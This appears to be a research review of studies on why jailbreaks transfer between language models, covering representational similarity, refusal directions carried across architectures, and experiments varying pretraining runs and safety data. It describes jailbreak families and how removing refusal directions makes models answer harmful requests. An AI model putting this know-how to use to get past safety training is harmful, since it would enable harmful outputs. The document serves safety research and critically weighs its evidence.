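### The nearest-neighbour measure

To compare two models' representations, Angell and colleagues ran both on the same 10,000 harmless instructions. They recorded each activation at the last token before the reply, at a layer four fifths of the way through the model. For every instruction, they then found the 100 others whose activations were closest, and treated each of these as a link from the instruction to its neighbour. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the sets of links in models A and B, the similarity of the models is the number of links they have in common divided by the number of distinct links in total:

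$$m(A, B) = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

For example, with four prompts and one nearest neighbour for each, model A might have the links 1→2, 2→1, 3→4 and 4→3, and model B the links 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→3. The models share three links, and only the nearest neighbour of prompt 2 differs. There are five distinct links in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

With 10,000 prompts and 100 neighbours per prompt, two models with randomly assigned neighbours would score only about 0.005. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

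The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours, so rotation and overall scale don't affect it, and it can compare models with different numbers of dimensions.

The researchers picked the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

### Similar models and transferable jailbreaks

In this sample, no pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the overall correlation between similarity and transfer as loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for whatever matters for transfer.

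The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign that the relationship strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so there are 15 pairs to compare. Three of those pairs are between 70B versions of Llama, and another is between two Qwen models. The full set has 190 distinct pairs, not the 380 the study reports, because both measures are the same whichever model comes first.

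*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that jailbreaks that use persona prompts transfer far more often than those that use ciphers. Its explanation is that prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, whereas ciphers exploit the quirks of particular models.

A simpler explanation, based on Wei and colleagues' account, is that models differ in whether they can read a cipher. Angell describes a similar problem with a jailbreak that removes the vowels from a request. The model may only half understand the altered request and give a useless reply.

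Adversarial suffixes also transferred less than persona prompts, and less than Angell had expected from the original work on them. Angell suspects the two work differently. Suffixes may interfere with the refusal direction, while persona prompts create a conflict between the goals of being helpful and being harmless. If so, similarity between representations is at most a general condition for transfer, and the details of transfer depend on the type of jailbreak.

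According to Angell, one of the most successful persona prompts in the set was extremely effective on three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and the Gemma 2 models, but weak on the rest.

### Family membership as a confounder

The pattern among the 190 pairs could come from shared ancestry. In 57 of the pairs, both models belong to the same family. Angell notes that such pairs tend to be more similar, which is expected if their developer trained both models on the same data or trained one to imitate the other. The two models may also have had much the same safety training. Any of these factors could both raise a pair's similarity score and make jailbreaks transfer well between its models. The 133 pairs from different families are a fairer test, although different developers' training data also overlap.

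*One Leak Away* (2025) gives an idea of how much shared ancestry alone can explain. It trained probes to predict, from a parent model's activations, whether a jailbreak would transfer to models fine-tuned from that parent. For descendants of Llama 2 7B Chat, the probes were right about 75% of the time or more from roughly the 15th layer onwards, even for a descendant not used to train them. Some of that accuracy could come from guessing the more common outcome. The result suggests that fine-tuned models keep weaknesses already visible in the parent. But the parent was a chat model with safety training, so its descendants inherited its way of refusing along with its general representations.

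A listener at Angell's talk objected that similar representations of harmless prompts cannot guarantee similar refusal behaviour. For example, a Llama model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse quite different things. Angell accepted that one could construct such a counterexample, but argued that harmless prompts make the hypothesis harder to confirm, so a correlation found with them is more impressive.

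That defence is reasonable but limited. Similarity on harmless prompts predicted something about jailbreaks, even though it has no built-in connection to refusal. However, all 20 models had already had safety training, so the sample contained no pair like the listener's, in which only one of two nearly identical models had learned to refuse. That may be why no similar pairs showed weak transfer.

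### Training one model to imitate another

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity between two models and see whether jailbreak transfer changed with it. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to harmless instructions, along with some of the student's own earlier refusals to preserve its safety training. The training data included none of the teacher's replies to harmful requests. If transfer depends on similar representations, jailbreaks from the student should then work better on the teacher.

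They did this with three pairs, each with a teacher and a student from different model families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Transfer from student to teacher also increased in all three pairs, both for the fixed set of prompts and for suffixes made separately on each student before and after training.

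The transfer rate for the fixed set rose because it is an average over only the prompts that are strong on the student, and training changed which prompts those were. No prompt became more effective against the teacher, since neither the prompts nor the teacher changed. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the student and 40 of them work on the teacher, a rate of 40%. If the student learns to resist 20 of the 60 that fail on the teacher, 80 strong prompts remain and the rate rises to 50%, even though the student has acquired no new weakness. The prompts that remain strong on the student are now a better guide to the teacher's existing weaknesses.

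Before training, one persona prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but worked poorly on Qwen's teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen became much more resistant to the prompt. Angell and colleagues say the student inherits the teacher's vulnerabilities, but in this case it seems to have inherited some of the teacher's resistance.

The suffixes are better evidence of a real increase in transfer because the researchers made new ones on the trained student, and these could differ in how well they worked on the teacher. Training made the student more useful for predicting and finding the teacher's weaknesses, which is good evidence that something relevant passed between the models.

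It is less clear that shared representations caused the greater transfer. The student learned directly from the teacher's words, so its outputs also became more like the teacher's. In Gupta and colleagues' derivation, matching outputs are enough for transfer. The greater similarity in activations could therefore have been only a by-product of the change in behaviour.

Representational similarity rose sharply at the start of training and then levelled off, but jailbreak transfer did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model.

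A listener asked whether further fine-tuning of any kind might have made the student more robust, regardless of the teacher. Angell replied that there was not enough evidence to say. Training the same student on a third model's answers would help answer this, because if transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, similarity to that teacher could not be the reason for the increase.

The experiment is also compatible with shared ancestry. Angell compares it to experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model picks up another model's preferences by training on that model's output about something unrelated. The paper's abstract on the conference website says that the training "causally increases transfer", while the version in the published proceedings says "systematically", a more cautious word that suits the evidence better.

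### Predicting vulnerability from behaviour alone

If similarity between outputs matters more than similarity between activations, vulnerability should be predictable without looking inside the models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tried this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, using 82 models from 24 providers, including closed ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

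They sent the same prompts to every model and used a separate text-embedding model to turn each reply into a vector that reflects its meaning. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A(q_j)$ be the average vector for model A's replies to prompt $q_j$. The distance between models A and B over $m$ prompts is

$$D_{AB} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu}_A(q_j) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_B(q_j)\right\rVert^2}$$

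Two models are close if they tend to give replies with similar meanings. The researchers used these distances to place the models on a map, normally with eight dimensions. In one test, they predicted each model's attack success rate from the rates of its five nearest neighbours.

The predictions were better than guessing the average rate for all models, whichever category of prompt the researchers used to build the map. For most categories, they were also better than guessing the average for other models from the same provider, so behaviour contained information about vulnerability beyond the provider's identity.

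This is not very surprising for harmful prompts, because a refusal and a harmful answer have different meanings, so a map built from such replies partly records which models refused. More interestingly, a category of non-harmful prompts predicted vulnerability about as well as a typical harmful category. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map captures a general behavioural posture. However, the non-harmful prompts came from the same adversarial conversations as the rest, and a language model had sorted them by intent, so some may still have provoked refusals.

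The researchers repeated the analysis on 100 copies of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their system prompts. Attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%, and the copies' positions on the map again helped identify the most vulnerable ones. Because the copies had identical weights, these differences came from their system prompts and not from pretraining or safety training.

Helm and colleagues also tested whether defences transfer. Each defence was a single example of a refused attack, placed before the user's prompt. For some of the models, they chose the most effective of 220 examples, then tried it on other models. A defence from the nearest model on the map reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 points for one from another model by the same provider. These figures come from searching the replies for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the replies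 instead, the reductions were closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points.

Much of this protection may have come from making the models refuse more prompts of all kinds, harmful or not. With the defences chosen for them, the models' compliance with non-harmful prompts fell from 73% to 41% by the phrase-based measure. The transfer of defences is therefore weak evidence that neighbouring models share a mechanism for recognising harm.

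The study also predicted only how often each model complies overall, not which prompts it complies with, so it did not measure jailbreak transfer. Two models could each comply with 30% of the attacks and have no successful attack in common. Angell and colleagues' measure tracks individual prompts, so the behavioural results cannot replace it. But those results show that groups of models with similar vulnerability can be found without internal measurements, so a correlation between activations and transfer need not mean that the activations cause the transfer.

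### Rotating a refusal direction into another architecture

Two models could have similar general representations but implement refusal differently, or the reverse. To compare refusal directly, researchers need a way to translate a direction from one model's activation space to the other's.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried to compare internal representations between models with different architectures. Most chat models are transformers, which rely on attention. A state-space model such as Falcon-Mamba instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B as their main transformers and Falcon-Mamba 7B as their main state-space model. They also tested RWKV-6, which keeps a different kind of running summary, and Zamba2, which combines attention with state-space layers.

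They ran two models on the same prompts and looked for the rotation that brought one model's activations as close as possible to the other's. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the two models' activations for the same prompts, the task is to find

$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q}\,\lVert XQ - Y\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{\top}Q = I$$

The condition on $Q$ means that it can rotate or reflect the space but cannot stretch it. A more flexible map might distort one model's activations until they fitted the other's, but a rotation can only succeed if the two sets of activations already have much the same shape. In Gupta and colleagues' thought experiment, an unknown rotation stops a vector from transferring, whereas here the researchers estimate the rotation and apply it to the vector.

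The researchers first trained a probe to recognise harmful prompts from a transformer's activations and used the rotation to apply it to Falcon-Mamba. On harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched wording, this probe and one trained on Falcon-Mamba both separated the two almost perfectly. For a harder test, they left out one category of prompts at a time. In the most difficult category, the AUROC was 0.75 for the rotated probe and 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own. The two scores rose and fell together across the categories.

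As a control, they fitted the rotation to mismatched pairs, matching each activation from one model with the other model's activation for a different prompt. The rotated probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, worse than guessing. The method therefore depends on the two models representing the same prompts in corresponding ways.

A probe shows only that information is present. To test whether Llama's refusal direction affects refusal in the other models, Bosco and Srinivasan rotated it into each model and removed it there. The table shows how often the models then gave unsafe answers to harmful requests. They put the random direction through the same map, but first removed any part of it that lay along the target model's own refusal direction.

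| Target model | No change | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, state-space parts | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention parts | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

In Falcon-Mamba, removing Llama's rotated direction had about the same effect as removing the model's own direction, which made it answer 41.5% of the requests. This is strong evidence that the rotated direction is relevant to refusal in Falcon-Mamba. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker, because removing a random direction also made it answer nearly a third of the requests. In Zamba2, almost all of the effect came from the state-space parts.

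Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the models share one representation of refusal, up to a rotation. But the test is less strict than it sounds, because a rotation can turn any single direction into any other, even though it cannot stretch a space. The researchers fitted their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, and the difference between these may be the largest source of variation in both models. A rotation could line up that difference even if little else matched. The results for left-out categories make this less likely, because they require the models' representations to match on kinds of harm that were not used in the fitting.

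The same study found that a direction calculated from a layer's output, before it was added to the running total, could control refusal. But a direction calculated from the running total itself usually made the model write nonsense when the researchers amplified it, except over a narrow range of low strengths.

### How the map's data affect the result

In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred refusal directions between many more models and varied the prompts used to fit the map. They tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families.

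Their map was a ridge regression, which predicts each number in the target's activation from a weighted sum of the numbers in the source's activation, with a penalty that discourages large weights. Unlike a rotation, it can stretch and shrink the space. They carried the source's refusal direction through the map, added it to the target's activations and counted how many harmless requests the target then refused. They compared this with the effect of the target's own refusal direction:

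$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the refusal rate with no intervention. If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, but refuses 80% with its own direction added and 40% with the carried direction added, the recovery $R$ is 50%. The researchers also removed the direction from the target and measured the drop in refusals of harmful requests in the same way. They averaged only over target models whose own direction worked properly, ten for addition and nine for removal.

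| Prompts used to fit the map | Recovery when adding | Recovery when removing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 71% |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless instructions | 102% | 82% |
| The same, with instructions from other datasets | 88% | 78% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | 4% |
| Ordinary questions, but carrying a random direction | 0% | 2% |

Adding as few as 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the ordinary questions raised recovery to 102%. With such instructions included, refusal directions transferred equally well within and between model families, and differences in model size hardly mattered. A direction from a 1B Llama model achieved 101% recovery in a 70B Llama model.

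Armstrong and colleagues use a measure they call coverage to explain why the prompts matter. A regression can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which the fitting prompts vary. For example, suppose the source model has two dimensions and its refusal direction is $(3, 4)$. If the prompts vary only along the first dimension, the map carries over $(3, 0)$ and loses the rest. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, coverage is the length of the surviving part divided by the original length, or $3/5 = 0.6$. Across more than 16,000 runs with refusal and two other kinds of direction, higher coverage was associated with higher recovery.

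Mathematics problems presumably vary little in anything related to refusal, so the map loses nearly all of the direction. This also helps explain why earlier maps between models sometimes failed when researchers fitted them on one subject and used them on another.

The recovery of 102% is less remarkable than it looks. If the fitting prompts include harmful and harmless instructions, a good map must send the source model's average activation for each group close to the target's average for that group. The refusal direction is the difference between those averages, so the mapped direction will be close to the target's own as long as both models clearly separate harmful from harmless instructions, even if they have little else in common. For the same reason, equal recovery within and between model families is only weak evidence against ancestry as an explanation of jailbreak transfer.

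The result from ordinary questions is more informative. Those questions gave the map no set of harmful requests to match up, yet it still recovered 54% of the refusal direction's effect. The 95% interval is wide, from 37% to 70%, but random directions had almost no effect. Part of what the refusal direction encodes must therefore lie along directions that models also use for ordinary text and that correspond between models from different developers. This favours shared general representations over a mechanism that post-training builds separately in each model. It also fits the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku that features for particular dangers respond mostly to ordinary pretraining text.

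Bosco and Srinivasan had trouble with directions calculated from the running total of activations, but Armstrong and colleagues used the running total throughout and saw very little broken text. Intervention strength may explain the difference. Armstrong and colleagues tested several strengths and used the lowest at which a model's own direction made it refuse at least half of the harmless requests. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that low strengths could work.

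Other attempts to transfer directions between models have been less successful. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed, also from 2026, in which a direction for misaligned behaviour changed behaviour in models from other families only about as much as random directions did. They also cite a report by Agarwal that such transfer becomes less reliable below about 1.7 billion parameters, though they did not see this problem in their own smallest models. Bosco and Srinivasan mention an earlier finding that copying a direction into another model without any map does not work, as expected from the rotation argument. Success with refusal may therefore not extend to every concept, and it always requires some data from both models.

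### From a shared direction to a shared weakness

Models with corresponding refusal directions can still differ in how vulnerable they are to the same jailbreak. In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiments, refusal directions transferred from Llama 3.1 8B to Falcon-Mamba and vice versa. But a jailbreak that dictates the start of the reply succeeded 98% of the time on Falcon-Mamba and only 25% of the time on Llama. Without a jailbreak, the two models complied with 10.5% and 2.5% of harmful requests, respectively. Llama may have a stronger version of the same mechanism, or it may have been trained against this kind of prompt.

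Amplifying the refusal direction also protected against some jailbreaks better than others. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, the researchers amplified Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. This reduced the success rate from 98% to 5% for the jailbreak that dictates an opening, but only from 81.5% to 30% for a role-play persona. In Mistral 7B, amplifying a single direction did not reduce the success of the role-play. Persona prompts transferred most often in Angell and colleagues' tests, so the jailbreaks that models most often share may be among those that a single shared refusal direction explains least well.

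## Training experiments that separate data from the pretraining run

Zou and colleagues suggested in 2023 that their jailbreak suffixes worked especially well on ChatGPT because the suffixes were developed using Vicuna, a model trained on ChatGPT's replies.

Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of shared training data. Some commercial systems resisted the suffixes better than ChatGPT did, but ChatGPT differed from them in its pretraining, safety training and filters, as well as in its connection to Vicuna. It may just have been easier to jailbreak. Comparing many released models would not help much, because models that share training data usually have other similarities too. A proper test needs models that differ in one of these respects at a time. It also needs a baseline, because two models trained separately on exactly the same data may already have different weaknesses.

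### 150 models with known histories

Chang and colleagues ran a test of this kind using base models from DataDecide, a public collection for comparing pretraining data. DataDecide covers 25 data recipes, each a particular source of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. Its developers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on each recipe three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training, including the same safety examples. They did this twice per base model, changing the order of the examples, which produced 150 chat models.

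They then collected 20 replies from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A judge model, WildGuard, labeled the refusals. A model's vulnerability to a prompt is the share of its coherent replies that are not refusals. To compare two models, the researchers correlated the models' vulnerabilities across all the prompts. A high correlation means that the same prompts tend to work best on both models, even if one model refuses more often overall.

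Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of vulnerability, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation between models A and B, and $\rho_A$ is the reliability of A's results, meaning how well they would correlate with results from 20 new replies. The researchers estimated reliability by comparing two halves of each model's replies and adjusting for the smaller samples. For example, a raw correlation of 0.93 between two models that each have a reliability of 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.93/0.945, or about 0.984.

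| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable | Effect kept by the strongest tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Switching to another run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and switching to another recipe as well lowered it by only 0.032 more. In all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest for pairs from the same run, lower for pairs from different runs on the same data, and lowest for pairs from different recipes. Chang and colleagues had predicted that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

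In the third column of the table, a jailbreak is reliable if it gets past refusal at least 90% of the time. About 22% of the prompts were this reliable on a typical model, so the carry-over rates of about 60% between separate runs are far above chance. The rate within a run is 75% rather than 100% mostly because some prompts are close to the cutoff. In 240,825 comparisons between models from the same run, only one prompt succeeded at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other.

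Most strong jailbreaks still transfer after retraining, but their relative effectiveness changes. The most effective prompts on one model kept about 93% of their effect on a model from another run, so the title *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* could overstate the difference. Many of the prompts used one of 91 jailbreak templates. The most successful template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other model 2.2% of the time within a run and 25.3% of the time between runs.

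Few prompts gave the same result on every model. In 12 models from three runs of one recipe, 151 of the 3,212 prompts (4.7%) were reliable jailbreaks for every model, and another 215 (6.7%) worked no more than one time in ten on any of them. Across all 150 models, each share was about 0.4%, though some decline is inevitable when the same result is required on more models.

A model's pattern of vulnerability is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the model with the most similar pattern among those with the other post-training order. It came from the same run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. The same method identified the data recipe of a new run in 24 of 50 attempts.

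Data had a larger effect on how often models failed. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. The recipe's share is uncertain, with an interval from 12% to 70%.

The 25 recipes are also not fully independent. They come from five groups of datasets, and several are mixtures or filtered versions of the same text. One unusually narrow recipe kept only the top 3% of documents as scored by an educational-quality classifier. Its models correlated at 0.647 with those from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between its own separate runs. Data very different from ordinary web text might therefore matter more than the average result implies.

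### Removing the general strength of prompts

Part of the agreement between models comes from the general strength of templates and the difficulty of requests. Chang and colleagues removed these effects in 1,212 human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench, each of which combines one of the 91 templates with one of 300 requests. For each model separately, they fitted

$$v_{tr} = m + a_t + b_r + e_{tr}$$

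where $v_{tr}$ is the vulnerability to template $t$ with request $r$, $m$ is the model's average, $a_t$ is the strength of the template and $b_r$ is how easily the model answers the request. The remainder, $e_{tr}$, belongs to that particular combination. They then compared the remainders between models.

| What the two models share | Correlation before | Correlation of the remainders |
|---|---|---|
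| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Data recipe only | 0.772 | 0.421 |
| Neither | 0.741 | 0.365 |

The gap between the first two rows widens from 0.210 to 0.525. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that template and request effects are identical in every model and make up 60% of the variation in vulnerability. The correlation within a run would then be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.946 = 0.98, and the correlation between runs would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.421 = 0.77. The common 60% raises both figures and hides most of the difference between them. (In reality, template strengths also differ somewhat between runs.)

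Strong prompts therefore explain much of the agreement between separately trained models, but not the remaining correlation of 0.365. That correlation shows that models from different runs and recipes still tend to fail on the same combinations of template and request.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

The random seed might explain why models from one run agree so closely. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed. The reruns used the same starting weights and data order, but small irregularities in the chips' arithmetic differed. In a short trial of such reruns, the weights differed after the first training step. By the end of the first full rerun, the distance between its weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the original's and those of a run with a different seed.

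Chat models built on the original run and the two reruns correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models built on runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models built on the same run. Chang and colleagues also trained two base models that each combined the starting weights from one run with the data order from another. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference.

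Some of the four explanations for transfer predict that weaknesses should survive retraining with the same data and post-training. They largely do, but each new run also has weaknesses of its own. Models from the same run evidently agree because they inherit the same trained network, and retraining does not fully reproduce that agreement.

### Refusal directions in separate runs

Two runs could have different weaknesses because they refuse by different mechanisms, or because different prompts trigger much the same mechanism. Chang and colleagues studied this in 12 models from three runs of one recipe. Removing each model's refusal direction raised the share of plain harmful requests it did not refuse from 26% to 94% on average.

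Refusal directions from the same run had an average cosine similarity of 0.947, while those from different runs averaged −0.021, making them almost perpendicular. The runs could still share a mechanism, since separate runs may use different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports such differences in coordinates among nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small base model. Features learned from one copy's activations described another copy's activations worse than guessing their average. Rotating the activations before applying the features restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, and the rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. Gupta and colleagues assumed a similar situation in their derivation. McCann describes the copies as computing the same function, but Chang and colleagues' separate runs do so only approximately, at least on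 jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues compared refusal across runs by fitting a rotation between them, as Bosco and Srinivasan had done between architectures. They then removed the first model's rotated refusal direction from the second model and measured the increase in non-refusals relative to the increase from removing the second model's own refusal direction.

| Direction removed | Average effect relative to the model's own direction |
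|---|---|
| From another model built on the same run | 101% |
| From a different run, without rotation | 0% |
| From a different run, rotated | 90% |
| From a different run, with a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts | 4% |

Refusal in separate runs therefore seems to depend on directions that correspond after a rotation, but the correspondence may be loose. In three models, rotated directions had at least 90% of the full effect even though their cosine similarity to any of the model's own candidate directions was only about 0.5. About half of the data for fitting the rotation came from chat-template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. When the rotation was fitted without those tokens, the rotated direction aligned poorly with the refusal directions of models from one of the runs. Chang and colleagues conclude that a rotation can carry a refusal direction from one run to another,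 but they do not conclude that the result is the second model's own direction.

They then asked whether different prompts activate the refusal direction in different runs. For two models from different runs, they compared the difference in activation along this direction on each prompt with the difference in how often the models refused. The model with relatively more activation tended to refuse more, with a correlation of 0.575. They measured activation at the last token before the reply in a late layer, a choice they made after exploring the first 12 models and then tested on models from the other 24 recipes. The layer and token position they had originally chosen gave a correlation of only 0.306.

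An intervention provided causal evidence. For each prompt, they changed model M's activation along its own refusal direction to match the relative level in model O, which came from another run. They left the rest of the activation alone. They measured how far this moved M's pattern of vulnerability towards O's:

$$\text{closure} = \frac{r(M', O) - r(M, O)}{r(M, T) - r(M, O)}$$

Here $M'$ is the edited model and $T$ is a second model built on M's own run. A closure of 0 means the edit made M no more like O, and 1 means M became as similar to O as it was to T. In the first three pairs, the correlation rose from 0.80–0.84 to about 0.90, compared with about 0.98 for models from the same run. Closure averaged 0.492 over 12 pairs. Giving M the same values on the wrong prompts made it much less like O.

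A single number per prompt can account for about half of the difference between separate runs. This is good evidence that two models can have similar refusal mechanisms and still have different weaknesses, because the same jailbreak reduces the refusal signal more in one than in the other. The intervention shows that differences between runs act through this signal, but they may begin in earlier layers, where the model interprets the prompt. The intervention was also tested on only one data recipe.

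Chang and colleagues also tried to compare harmfulness directions, using the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had done. In 71 of 75 runs, activation along this direction depended almost entirely on which token came last. This may be because 84% of the harmful instructions used to compute the direction ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. Other studies that measure harmfulness at this position could have the same problem if their harmful and harmless instructions differ in details like this.

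### Changing the safety data

The correlation of 0.779 between models from different recipes shows that much of the agreement does not require the same pretraining corpus. But all 150 models have the same architecture, size and post-training, any of which could make them fail on the same prompts. These similarities seem to matter, because the 150 models had a lower average correlation, 0.636, with OLMo 2 1B, a chat model from the research institute Ai2. That model is about the same size, and Chang and colleagues closely followed its post-training method.

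They tested the role of post-training more directly by replacing the safety examples, which made up about 13% of the data in the first stage of post-training, with examples from other public safety datasets. They kept the rest of the post-training data the same. With the new safety data, models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.966 and models from different runs at 0.788, so the effect of the run was about as large as before.

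Comparing models across the two sets of safety data gave very different results. All the models in this table have the same pretraining data, and those with common safety data have the original set. The last two columns separate the prompts by source.

| What the two models share | All jailbreaks | WildJailbreak | HarmBench, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and safety data | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
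| Safety data only | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Run only | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Neither | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Across all prompts, changing the safety data made more difference than changing the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and they limit their conclusion about pretraining runs to models with the same post-training.

The effect appeared mainly on the WildJailbreak prompts. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, so models trained on it probably learned to handle such prompts similarly. On HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks, sharing a pretraining run led to slightly more agreement than sharing safety data. Which matters more therefore depends on how closely a jailbreak resembles the safety examples. Models that shared neither still correlated at 0.684 on the HarmBench prompts, but they had the same pretraining corpus,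 architecture and remaining post-training data.

This check is more relevant to the Vicuna hypothesis than the comparison of pretraining recipes, because that hypothesis concerns fine-tuning data. It shows that fine-tuning data can strongly affect which jailbreaks work, but not that a model trained on another model's replies picks up that model's weaknesses. The closest evidence for that comes from Angell and colleagues, who increased jailbreak transfer by training one model on another's harmless answers. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on replies from different chat models, then check whether suffixes made on each copy work best on the chat model that supplied its replies.

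### Judge errors and model size

WildGuard overcounted non-refusals. In an audit of 400 replies, it identified nearly all the replies that two human annotators considered non-refusals, but the annotators agreed with only 53% of its non-refusal labels. Correcting for this lowers the models' average vulnerability from 53% to 28%.

Such errors could also exaggerate the similarity of models from the same run. These models often write almost identical replies, so the judge may make the same mistake about both. To check this, the annotators labelled 1,200 replies from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Correlation was higher for pairs from the same run than for pairs from different runs, by 0.156 with the human labels (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) and by 0.203 with the judge's labels for the same replies. The effect of the run is therefore probably real, but the human check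 leaves its size quite uncertain.

The models were also very small by current standards. The gap between sharing a run and sharing only data was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. With a judge that counted only harmful replies, the gap instead grew from 0.064 to 0.165. Neither trend is a sound basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger. Larger models might learn more similar representations, as Angell and colleagues' results tentatively suggest, and developers also give them more extensive safety training.

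### How the results fit with representation similarity

Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between models with similar representations. The importance of the run might count against this finding if models trained on the same data represent prompts in much the same way, as one might expect. Chang and colleagues did not calculate Angell and colleagues' similarity measure, so nobody knows how similar the separate runs were by that measure.

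The two findings are compatible. Models built on the same pretraining run start post-training with identical representations, and they have almost identical weaknesses. Separate runs may develop moderately similar representations whether or not their data recipes match, which would explain why the correlations of 0.811 and 0.779 are so close. This is roughly what the platonic representation hypothesis predicts.

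The results limit what representation similarity can explain. Changing only the safety data greatly altered which jailbreaks worked, but it would probably not change representations of ordinary text as much. Chang and colleagues' models would allow a good test. Researchers could measure representation similarity for every pair of models with the same post-training, then check whether it predicts the agreement in jailbreak success that remains after removing the general strength of templates and requests.

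### Text seen at the end of pretraining

Small differences late in pretraining can also affect refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining from one partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B in six branches. Each branch received 500 million tokens from a different source, about 1% of the training up to that point. One source was general web text, and another contained harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All the branches then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal.

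After fine-tuning, the branches refused harmful requests about equally often and scored similarly on tests of general ability. Training them to give replies that people would prefer then reduced refusal by 32 percentage points in the web-text branch and 24 in the safety-text branch. Training them to solve arithmetic problems instead reduced refusal by 17 points in the web-text branch and 6 in the safety-text branch.

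The order of the training text affected how much refusal fell. Another pair of branches was trained on the same safety text and web text, but in opposite orders. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, refusal fell by 2.6 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the branch trained on it first.

Lu and colleagues used plain harmful requests, so their experiment does not show whether jailbreaks would transfer between the branches. They did find that two models can look equally safe after fine-tuning and still respond differently to later training. A common ancestor may therefore not guarantee common weaknesses, at least when the models were trained on different text just before post-training.

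Other results suggest that the safety text had limited benefit. The branch that received it also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the branches' replies were. The protection also shrank when the 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of pretraining. It fell from about 9 percentage points at the original 1% share to 0.5 points in a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens.

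### Whether refusal structure exists before post-training

Refusal training may create the structure that controls refusal, or it may use structure that pretraining has already built. Chang and colleagues call this question unsettled, citing studies that tracked refusal through post-training and others that tracked it through pretraining checkpoints.

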